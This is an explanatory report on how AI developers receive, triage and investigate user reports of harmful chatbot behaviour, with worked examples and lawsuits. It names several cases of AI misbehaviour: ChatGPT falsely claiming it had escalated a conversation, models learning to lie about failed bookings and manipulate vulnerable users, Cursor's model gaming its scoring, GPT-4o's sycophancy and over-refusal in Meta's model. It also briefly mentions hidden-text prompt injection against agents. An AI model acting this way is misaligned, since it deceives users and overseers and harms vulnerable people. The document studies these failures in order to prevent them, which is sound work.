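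The reporter's location matters because laws differ. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted to know the reporter's country partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The country is usually enough, so there is usually no need to ask for a home address.

Staff also need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to. If a jailbreak is already on X, other people can copy it, so the report should move up the queue. If a researcher intends to publish in 30 days, the company has a deadline. Recipients called this information critical, yet only the CERT and Google forms asked for it. Publication matters less for bad medical advice, which gives an attacker little to exploit. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities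 and puts most problems with model behaviour in a separate category.

Someone reporting on another person's behalf needs a few different questions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyses 185 reports, includes a form for second-hand accounts. Its questions cover the affected person's age and country, the chatbot they used, how their behaviour changed and the reporter's relationship to them. The swimming coach could answer most of these. She shouldn't have to name the girl unless staff need the name to find the conversation or help the girl.

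### Wording the questions

Frik and colleagues tested a feedback form on 13 eBay customers, most of whom found a list of eight preset problems about the right length. Participants tended to read "unsafe" as physical danger, and doubted that they could judge whether something broke privacy or copyright law. The researchers recommend the labels "Inappropriate or harmful" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue" instead. An "Other" option needs a text box, because leaving it out can give the impression that the company wants only predictable complaints.

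A text box label that asks people to describe what happened would be better than "Do you have any other feedback?", which some participants took to mean that the box was only for problems missing from the list. Many said they probably wouldn't bother with a screenshot in most cases, and all of them would rather have the software capture it.

A chatbot could help people write their reports, but it might also introduce mistakes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which considers this kind of help for reporting illegal content, warns that users may be misled by the AI's errors. If the man accepts a draft that names the wrong medicine, staff will investigate the wrong fault. The form should keep his own words alongside any AI summary.

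Bounty programmes can reasonably demand more evidence, because paying for reports attracts people who want the money. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one programme that had to change. A demonstration that works when staff repeat it is much harder to fake than a fluent description, which now takes little effort to produce.

### Anonymous reports

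Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation or embarrassment, but it prevents staff from asking follow-up questions. A teenager reporting a chatbot's advice about self-harm may not want a reply in an inbox her parents read, but the man with the bruises would probably like one.

FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains why they are useful, which is a sensible default for any public form. Frik and colleagues tried a switch that let people withhold their user ID. Most participants were not very worried about being identified. A few doubted the switch worked, and a few thought it was for requesting a follow-up. A box labelled "Email address, if you would like a reply" would be clearer.

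A report without an email address can still identify the person who sent it if the app attaches their account, or if the description names a rare illness and a small town. FLARE-AI's design includes automatic scans for personal information in free text.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Sending child sexual abuse material may be illegal even when it is sent as evidence, and this applies to AI-generated images too. An ordinary upload button could therefore lead a well-meaning user to commit a crime and put illegal files on the company's systems. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this.

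FLARE-AI blocks these reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities. The paper's main text puts the question about such material third, while its appendix puts it first. Asking it first is safer because people see the warning before they describe anything. Some may not realise that the question applies to them, so the warning also appears if they later choose a category such as harm to children. Developers also asked for a final check that no illegal material is attached.

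Blocking the report completely may mean the developer never learns that its model can produce such images. Child safety experts proposed splitting the report in two. The prompts and images would go to a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The developer would learn from a separate report, without any of that material, which model was involved and that there was a risk. Some experts would also leave out the free-text box, because even a detailed description could be illegal to distribute.

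This split is the better design for a company's own form, as long as its lawyers approve the details. The company could also ask when the conversation took place, so that a few authorised staff can investigate without the user having to send anything illegal.

### Sending one report to several companies

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models usually has to report it to each company. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had already called for shared standards and infrastructure, and FLARE-AI is an attempt to build some.

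One of its routes sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The researcher doesn't have to know which other products share the weakness.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also share some information directly with each other under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum describes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement covers exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It probably wouldn't cover bad advice about one medicine.

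Two newer proposals would widen the sharing. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites comments on a plan for organisations to learn confidentially from one another's AI security incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) points out that the plan has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. The summary in the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* mentions a national database and covers "failures, and other flaws" as well as vulnerabilities, so medical errors might qualify.

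Wider sharing has drawbacks. An unfixed jailbreak is more likely to leak if a dozen organisations have it, and the man may not want that many companies to read about his clot. A company's form could ask separately for permission to pass the report on with the person's contact details removed.

### A poor report and a good one

Suppose the man used the chatbot on his pharmacy chain's website and now fills in the chain's public form. The table shows a poor report and a good one about the same answer.

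| Question | Poor report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Your AI gives dangerous medical advice. Fix it. | I said I take apixaban, a blood thinner, and bruise easily. It told me to stop the tablets until the bruises faded. |
| What should it have told you? | Blank | My pharmacist told me to carry on, because stopping suddenly could bring on another clot. |
| Is there anything the chatbot didn't know? | Blank | I had a clot in my leg in 2023. I hadn't mentioned it. |
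| Was anyone harmed? | Blank | No. I rang the pharmacist before stopping. |
| Did it happen again? | Blank | I asked again in three new chats. It told me to stop in two of them. |
| Which product and version? | The chatbot | The chat window on your website. I don't know the version. |
| When, and in which country? | Blank | 3 November 2026, about 9.15 pm, Ireland |
| Can you share the conversation? | No | Screenshots attached |
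| Have you posted about this publicly? | Blank | No |
| Email address, if you would like a reply | Blank | Given |

An investigator with the poor report doesn't know which medicine it concerns or whether the chatbot told someone to start taking it, stop taking it or double the dose, and she has nobody to ask. If the chain keeps its chats and its privacy rules allow it, she could search them for medical advice, but she might find thousands of conversations. Otherwise she can only count the report as a complaint about medical advice and see whether others like it arrive.

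With the good report, she can look up which model, instructions and leaflets the chatbot was using that evening, and ask the same question herself. If it gives the bad advice two times in three, there is only about a 1% chance that she won't see it in four attempts. She can then add the old clot to the question. If the chatbot tells her to keep taking the tablets, part of the problem is that it didn't ask why he was taking them. She would not have known to try this from the conversation alone, because he never mentioned the clot there.

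Ten questions are a lot to ask of someone doing the company a favour. If he had reported from inside the chat, the software could have filled in the product, version, time and conversation. Only the description needs to be compulsory, and his two sentences about apixaban would have been enough for her to start testing.

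## Staffing the channel and sorting the reports

The investigator could start testing the apixaban answer only because someone, or some software, had sent the man's report to her and not to the people who handle refunds. A large developer may have to sort thousands of messages a day, and a few of them will be about people in danger.

### From the inbox to the right desk

The company should first acknowledge the report. Software can send the acknowledgement in seconds, with a reference number and, if the report mentions self-harm, the number of a crisis line. The acknowledgement shouldn't promise a review unless the company will do one, because people may stop looking for other help once they think somebody is dealing with the problem.

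If ten customers report that a chatbot told them to stop taking a blood thinner, one investigator should get all ten duplicate reports, and the company should record how many there were. Software that groups reports too broadly can hide a report of a stroke among complaints about cough medicine, so each group should be handled as urgently as its most serious report. A second message from the same person needs more care than other duplicates, because it often means that nobody dealt with the first.

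Some warning signs are visible only when messages are read together. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a wave of puzzling emails that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was revealing secrets of the universe to them. They weren't complaining, and any one of the emails could pass for fan mail, but together they were one of the first signs that ChatGPT was destabilising some of its users. A company that sorts only complaints sent to its official address would miss emails like these, so whoever opens the executives' mail needs to know where to forward them.

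Staff or software then classify the report by subject, rate its severity and route it to a team. Much of the classifying is already done if the form included questions about whether anyone was harmed and whether someone could misuse the flaw.

The last step, for a few reports, is to *escalate* them, which means handing the case to someone who can act at once by suspending an account, turning off a feature or calling the police. The rule for escalating must be simple enough for a new support agent to follow on a night shift, such as "If the report names a person in danger, phone the duty manager."

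### A severity scale

The scale below is an example, not an industry standard. The times show how soon a person first looks at the report, and a fix may take much longer.

| Level | What the report describes | A person reads it within |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergency | Someone may soon die or be badly hurt, or an attacker is harming people now | 1 hour, day or night |
| 2. Urgent | Serious harm has happened, or could easily happen if the fault remains | 24 hours, including weekends |
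| 3. Important | Limited harm, such as lost work, that the model may cause again | 5 working days |
| 4. Routine | A small mistake or an annoyance | No fixed time; staff look at the totals each week |

Here is how it would apply to five reports.

| Report | Level | Team | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl writes that her friend has told a chatbot he will kill himself tonight | 1 | User safety | There may be only hours to help him |
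| A chatbot told a man to stop his blood thinner, but he rang his pharmacist | 2 | Model behaviour | The next person may not ring anyone |
| Hidden text makes an agent email a user's files to a stranger; a researcher tried it only on her own account | 2 | Security | The attack works, but there is no sign that a thief knows about it |
| A coding agent deleted the wrong file | 3 | Model behaviour | A programmer lost an afternoon's work, and others may too |
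| An answer got the date of a battle wrong | 4 | None; software counts it | One such report needs no action |

The report from the man with the bruises is the easiest to misjudge. He writes calmly and nobody was harmed, so a scale based only on harm already done would rank his report with the one about the battle. It makes more sense to rank reports by how bad the outcome could be, how soon it could happen and how many other people might get the same answer.

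A report's rating also has to change when the facts change. The hidden text becomes an emergency if a thief starts using it. The swimming coach's report about skipped meals would start at level 2 and move to level 1 if the girl collapsed at training.

### Which team takes which reports

Support takes questions about accounts and payments, and usually anything that arrives without a clear label. User safety, which many companies call trust and safety, takes reports about people in danger, children, and customers who use the model to hurt someone. Security takes reports of attacks and stolen data. The people who work on the model's behaviour take reports of wrong or harmful answers that no attacker provoked. Legal staff take court orders and copyright claims, and should hear the same day about any death or other event that might start a reporting deadline.

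The pharmacy chain has no team that can retrain a model, so its support staff need a contact at the developer and permission to forward the report.

One group of specialists can't handle every report. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, security work needs people who know networks, cryptography and access controls, while safety problems can involve philosophy and cognitive science as well as computing. Models also produce answers in many languages, and a reviewer who reads only English can't judge a complaint about an answer in Tagalog.

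They also warn that companies that manage security and safety entirely separately will miss risks. For example, if hidden text makes a health chatbot give dangerous advice, the security team has to block the attack while the model team works out why the model followed the hidden instructions. One named person should be responsible for the report until both teams have finished, or each may assume that the other is handling it.

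### How much work software can save

In an invented example, a developer receives 50,000 reports a week, of which 100 are serious, meaning level 1 or 2 on the scale above. If people spent two minutes on every report, the work would take about 1,670 hours a week, or 42 full-time jobs, and difficult cases would need longer.

Suppose a developer receives 50,000 reports a week, 100 of them serious, and a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) reads them first. If it catches 95% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, staff receive 95 serious reports and 1,497 others. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 265 hours a week, or seven full-time jobs. The classifier misses five serious reports.

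The developer could set the classifier to flag more reports. The last row of the table assumes it would then catch 98% of serious reports and wrongly flag 10% of the rest.

| Method | Reports people read each week | Hours | Serious reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything for two minutes | 50,000 | 1,670 | None, if nobody makes a mistake |
| Classifier, normal setting | 1,592 | 265 | 5 |
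| Classifier, cautious setting | 5,088 | 848 | 2 |

The cautious setting finds three more serious reports but takes 583 more hours of work, or about 194 hours per additional report. A company might reasonably use the cautious setting for reports about suicide and children and keep the normal setting for the rest.

Responding quickly also adds to the staffing cost. If the 1,592 reports arrive evenly through the week, they create about 95 minutes of work every hour, so meeting the one-hour limit for emergencies requires two people on duty day and night. That takes nine full-time jobs instead of seven, not counting holiday cover. The work is also dull, since only about 1 in 17 of the flagged reports is serious, and reviewers may start dismissing reports too quickly.

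Checking a small random sample of the 48,408 reports that the classifier didn't flag is unlikely to find any of the five serious ones it missed. A sample of 1,000 would take 33 hours to read and have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read nearly 22,000. Finding no serious reports in the sample would also be only weak evidence that the classifier works well. If it had missed 50 of the 100 serious reports, a random 1,000 would still contain none of them about a third of the time.

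Staff should therefore look where mistakes are likely. Classifiers usually give each report a score, so staff can check reports that scored just below the cut-off. If four of the five missed reports are among the 2,000 closest to it, a random 1,000 from that group would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. Second messages from the same person and reports in less common languages are also worth checking.

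Using a language model as the classifier creates two further problems. First, reports about hijacked agents often contain the text that hijacked them, which could hijack the classifier too, so the classifier should be able to label reports but not close them, send email or open links. Second, the developer may sort reports with the same model that made the mistake. If that model treats stopping apixaban because of bruises as sensible, it may rate the man's report as routine.

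### Allan Brooks's complaints to OpenAI

Human reviewers can also fail to recognise a serious report. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. It persuaded him that he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. After about three weeks, Google's Gemini chatbot helped him realise that none of it was real, and he tried to alert OpenAI.

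Allan Brooks began by asking ChatGPT to report itself. According to the amended complaint in his lawsuit, *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it described several critical flags and an upcoming manual review by safety staff.

ChatGPT told a user that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, but it had not. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and studied safety there, read the whole exchange of more than a million words. He found ChatGPT's claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had gained the ability to report conversations, and the company confirmed that it had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). ChatGPT also can't see whether automatic systems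 have flagged a conversation (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

The transcript and OpenAI's own answer to Adler therefore support the finding that the escalation was false. Other developers should test for the same fault, because Brooks's first instinct, to tell the chatbot about the problem, was a natural one. Some of the eBay customers in the study by Frik and colleagues wanted to do the same. A developer can train its model to say that it can't file reports and to link to the form, or give the model a tool that files a report and returns a reference number.

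Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support address. He offered full transcripts, described a severe psychological effect and said he feared for other users. According to the complaint, he had to send several emails before a person replied. The support agent told him his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

According to Nolan, Adler found the responses from OpenAI's support team largely generic or misdirected. They offered advice on personalisation settings, and Landymore reports that this included how to change the name ChatGPT used for Brooks. Adler also faulted support for not escalating the case to the Trust and Safety team. He presumably worked from Brooks's emails rather than OpenAI's internal records, so he may not have known if someone had passed the case on without telling Brooks. Even so, a user who reports that a product has severely harmed him should not need several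 attempts to reach a person.

Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler advised staffing support teams with experts trained to handle traumatic experiences like Brooks's. Adler also showed how software could have helped by running OpenAI's own published classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, which included more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers marked 83% of those messages as over-validating him and 86% as showing unwavering agreement. A company could run the same check on any conversation submitted with a report and move the worst ones up the queue, even if the report itself is vague.

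OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. It called his case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" in a comment to Milton (2026) for *Man vs. Machine*. Neither reply mentions the support desk. Brooks's claim that OpenAI's design choices caused his crisis remains an allegation, and the company had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026.

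### A lawsuit over a warning about a user

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says the company ignored her when she reported that one of its users was stalking her. Edelson PC filed her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), in San Francisco that April. She has no access to the man's chats, so she relies on documents he sent her, his descriptions of the chats, changes she saw in him, and emails with OpenAI that he copied her on.

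The complaint quotes emails for these events:

- On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day.
- On 29 August, OpenAI told him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored it.
- On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI's trust and safety address and its support address. She named the man as her former boyfriend and stalker, gave his email address, and said that he had used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and had sent one to her family, friends and managers. She asked for a permanent ban.
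- On 14 November, the support address replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was carefully reviewing it.

Doe says she heard nothing more. The complaint alleges that the man threatened her over the following weeks and that on 31 December he used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message, which he sent to her and her family. If so, he still had access seven weeks after her report. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

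Other parts of the complaint are inferences. It alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety staff looked at the account in August and saw conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". But Doe knows the title from a screenshot the man sent her in late September, and the complaint elsewhere uses it as evidence that he got worse after OpenAI restored his account. The screenshot doesn't prove the conversation existed in August. Doe also can't know from OpenAI's silence whether anyone there opened the man's account after she wrote.

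OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The temporary order was meant to protect Doe while the case went on, and the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had ignored her.

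Even if the allegations turn out to be only partly true, the case shows why a reviewer needs the account's history. Doe's message described months of harassment but no explicit threat to kill or injure her, so it might have started at level 2 on the scale above. It belongs at level 1 once the reviewer knows that OpenAI had banned the man for weapons activity 11 weeks earlier. A support agent who sees only the email can't know that, so software should automatically attach any earlier bans and appeals to the report.

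A reviewer also can't just believe whoever reports first. The man considered himself the victim of abuse, and a stalker could use a reporting channel to get his target banned. The reviewer has to check the reported account before banning it permanently, but can limit it for a day or two in the meantime if someone may be in danger.

### What companies disclose about their staff

OpenAI mentions automated systems and a trained team, and Anthropic mentions a monitored inbox and a support bot, but neither discloses much more. Outside companies host some of the security work. For example, OpenAI's security form is on Bugcrowd, a service similar to HackerOne.

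Neither developer appears to publish how many people read user reports, how many of them work for contractors, which languages they cover, or whether anyone is on duty at night. They also don't seem to publish the error rates of the software that sorts reports. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether either company is closer to the 42 jobs in the example above or to seven.

According to the two lawsuits, Doe wrote to both addresses but got her answer from support, signed only "Jomar", and the reply to Brooks had no surname either. It's unclear from these signatures whether the writers were employees, contractors or software with a human name. OpenAI's receipt for the man's appeal warned of delays because of "a high volume of requests", but the company rejected the appeal within hours and reversed that decision a day later. A reviewer may have corrected an honest mistake, or nobody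 may have looked closely either time. Internal records could settle the question if the case gets far enough for the court to order OpenAI to produce them.

### AI-written reports

Reviewers also have to deal with reports that took almost no effort to write. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free and widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written by AI. He said that fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. If each report takes an hour to check, reviewers spend more than 20 hours for every real vulnerability they find. GitHub restructured its own bounty in 2026 for a similar reason.

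Both programmes paid for reports, so a form that pays nothing should have less of this problem, although people can still flood it out of malice or confusion. No large AI developer appears to have published what share of its ordinary user reports are AI-written.

Filters can remove many worthless reports, but they also reject some real ones. Suppose a bounty gets 1,000 reports, 50 of them real, and a filter rejects 90% of the worthless ones and 10% of the real ones. Staff would have 140 reports left to check, about a third of them real. But the filter would also have rejected five real reports, and the people who sent them might publish the flaws they found or never report anything again.

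A filter that looks for signs of AI writing is especially unfair to people who use a chatbot because they write poorly in English. AI can also help people find and describe real flaws. Testing the content is better, for instance by requiring a demonstration that staff can run. That works for a bounty, but the swimming coach has nothing to demonstrate. Limits on new senders would also suit a public form poorly, because most people who report a danger will be writing for the first time.

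An AI-written report can also reveal a real problem even when its claims are worthless. While Brooks still believed in his discovery, ChatGPT helped him write to the US National Security Agency, Canada's federal police and others about a threat to encryption. If a security team received such an email written by its own company's chatbot, it would be right to reject the mathematics, but it should forward the email to user safety as good evidence that the model was reinforcing a user's delusion.

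Something similar may have happened in the Doe case. After OpenAI restored the man's account, according to Edelson PC, he sent its Trust and Safety team a link to a ChatGPT-generated report that scored Doe's behaviour and gave her full name. The team replied with login instructions. He then wrote that he was producing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them, and attached a long list of file names. A spam filter might well have discarded these emails, and a tired reviewer would be tempted to do the same, even though they named the woman who would ask OpenAI for help ten weeks later.

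## Investigating a report, changing the model and answering the reporter

Suppose the man's report about apixaban has reached an investigator at the pharmacy chain. She knows what he asked, when, and what his pharmacist told him. Before anyone changes the chatbot, she needs to reproduce the bad answer and find out how often the chatbot gives it.

### Reproducing the answer

Because the chatbot's answers vary, the investigator should ask the man's question many times, in a new chat each time. She should recreate the chatbot as it was that evening, with the same model version, instructions and leaflets. If the chain has since changed models, she should test the current one too, because customers may still be at risk.

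The calculation is the same as for rare failures in pre-release testing. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 2% of runs, she needs *n* runs, where 0.98^*n* is at most 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.98 gives 148.3, so she needs 149 runs.

| How often the fault occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
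| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An investigator who stops after 20 runs has a 67% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 2% of runs. If she gets 149 good answers and no bad ones, the fault is probably rarer than 2% under the conditions she tested, but the reporter could still be right.

In this case, she asks 200 times and the chatbot tells her to stop the tablets 60 times, or 30% of the time, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 37%. The man got the bad advice in two of his three repeat attempts, but that could easily happen by chance at a rate of 30%.

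If she wants another AI model to grade the 200 answers, it should see the pharmacist's advice, because models can be poor at noticing problems that users have noticed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had worked, and asked an AI judge that hadn't seen the complaint which revision was better. It chose the working one 34% of the time for the stronger model's revisions and 54% for the weaker model's.

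Another AI judge decided which problems counted as fixed. It agreed only weakly with a human check on real conversations, but strongly on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. On the corrupted answers, the judge chose the stronger model's working revision 54.6% of the time. The investigator should still read some of the answers herself.

### Finding the cause

The fault could come from the model, the chain's instructions, the website's code or the servers that run the model. She can tell these apart by changing one at a time and asking the question another 200 times. The results below are invented.

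| What she changes | Bad answers in 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Removes the leaflets | 57 |
| Sends the question directly, without the website's code | 61 |
| Uses a different group of servers | 62 |
| Removes an instruction to answer in two sentences and ask no questions | 14 |
| Adds that the customer once had a clot | 5 |

The small differences in the first four rows are probably due to chance. Most of the fault comes from the chain's own instruction, which stops the chatbot from asking why someone takes a medicine. But the model still gives the bad advice 7% of the time without that instruction, so the developer also has something to fix. The chain can send the developer the question and the results without the man's name or medical history.

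The developer can then look for a cause in the model's training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation into a much less serious problem. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem especially alarming, but staff and users noticed a bigger one with GPT-5.4.

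A second analysis showed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Staff then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without mentions of the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to favour answers that mentioned them. The habit had also spread to answers that did not use this personality. The people who complained could not have known this, which is a good reason to ask users to describe what they saw and leave staff to find the cause.

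### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | How soon it can work | Whom it reaches | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Hours | Everyone who uses that product | The model may ignore them, or other answers may get worse |
| Add a filter | Days | Users of every product it covers | It may block good answers, such as an explanation of why surgeons pause blood thinners before an operation |
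| Train the model further | Usually weeks or months | Users of every product that adopts the new version | Unrelated behaviour may change |
| Withdraw the version | About a day | Everyone who uses it | People lose its improvements, and the previous version may have the same fault |

A company often needs more than one of these fixes. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they also had to add an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

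Further training can work very well on a narrow fault. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters often answered Hindi messages in English. The team trained the model on corrected examples of real failures and fixed a bias towards English in the software that scored its answers. On a hard test, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. Training can also have side effects. In two early versions, the model wrongly refused more than 30% of harmless requests in internal tests, which the team attributes to overcautious safety tuning.

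The pharmacy chain should first change its instructions to the model. It replaces the ban on questions with an instruction to ask why a customer takes a medicine before advising on it, and the bad answers fall to 4 in 200. At that rate, if 1,000 customers a week ask something similar, about 20 would still get dangerous advice. So until the developer improves the model, the chain adds a filter that holds any answer about stopping a blood thinner until a pharmacist has checked it. Withdrawing the model would make sense only if an older one did better on the same test.

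### Testing against a recurrence

The chain and the developer should both add the case to the tests they run before each release. The man's exact question isn't enough, because training might fix the answer to that wording and nothing else. The tests should include other blood thinners, other languages and customers who don't say why they take the tablets. They should also include someone with heavy bleeding who needs urgent help, in case the model has learned to tell everyone to carry on. Staff can write these questions themselves, so the man's own words don't need to stay in the test set for years.

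Because a model's answers vary, it can pass or fail a test by chance. If the rule is no bad answers in 149 runs, a model that gives bad answers 2% of the time will fail the test 95% of the time. But a model that gives them 0.5% of the time will also fail about half the time, so two equally good versions may get different results. It is better to record each version's rate of bad answers and have a person look at every bad answer.

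The developer should keep these questions out of its training data. Otherwise, the model may learn to answer them without getting better at advising customers.

### Reports as evidence and ratings as a reward

The investigator used the man's report as evidence of where to look. She then checked what had happened and relied on a pharmacist's knowledge to decide what the chatbot should have told him. If the report had been false or mistaken, she would have lost some time, but the model would not have changed.

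Developers can also use ratings as a reward in training. The model produces answers, software scores them partly by how users would probably rate them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is cheap and can use millions of ratings because nobody has to decide whether a particular answer was right, but it teaches the model to produce answers that people tend to like when they rate them. A customer who is tired of bruising from his tablets might give a thumbs-up to advice to stop taking them, and only learn that the advice was dangerous when he rings the pharmacist.

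Even honest complaints may be unsuitable for training a model that everyone uses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to every user who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has a fair point, but most people who ask for pasta don't need a vegan recipe.

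### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI learned how badly ratings can mislead. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, and it finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

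Staff monitored early use and users' feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from flattery, and let more people test models before release. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good report on a service outage.

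The second account describes an update that combined several changes, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so their contribution is unknown.

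The tests before release had mostly looked good, but none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company released it because of that result. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the company had just started using as a reward in training. If users prefer flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour a flattering model, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

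OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It admitted it had not announced the update in advance, and promised to describe even subtle changes and their known limitations.

### Research on models that learn to please raters

Researchers had warned about this before it happened. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence by simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of the simulated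 users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of it. When another AI removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and used no real people. The study therefore shows that ratings can teach manipulation, but not how often this happens in products.

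*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real users' conversations with Claude, found that chats with the potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. At Meta, Nie and colleagues tried to predict users' reactions and concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave no rating when a character asked a useful question and rated the final answer instead, which favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. Meta kept the predictions only as one of several scores for choosing training examples.

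This matters especially for the pharmacy chatbot, which needs to learn to ask a question. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings could undo the fix.

The coding tool Cursor trains its model directly on how users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of the model every five hours. In a trial, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to cheat in two ways. It made broken requests to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company had been discarding those examples. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Staff corrected the scoring both times. This kind of training is easier for Cursor because it can check whether a programmer keeps the code, whereas the developer of a chatbot that gives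 medical advice rarely finds out what happened to the patient.

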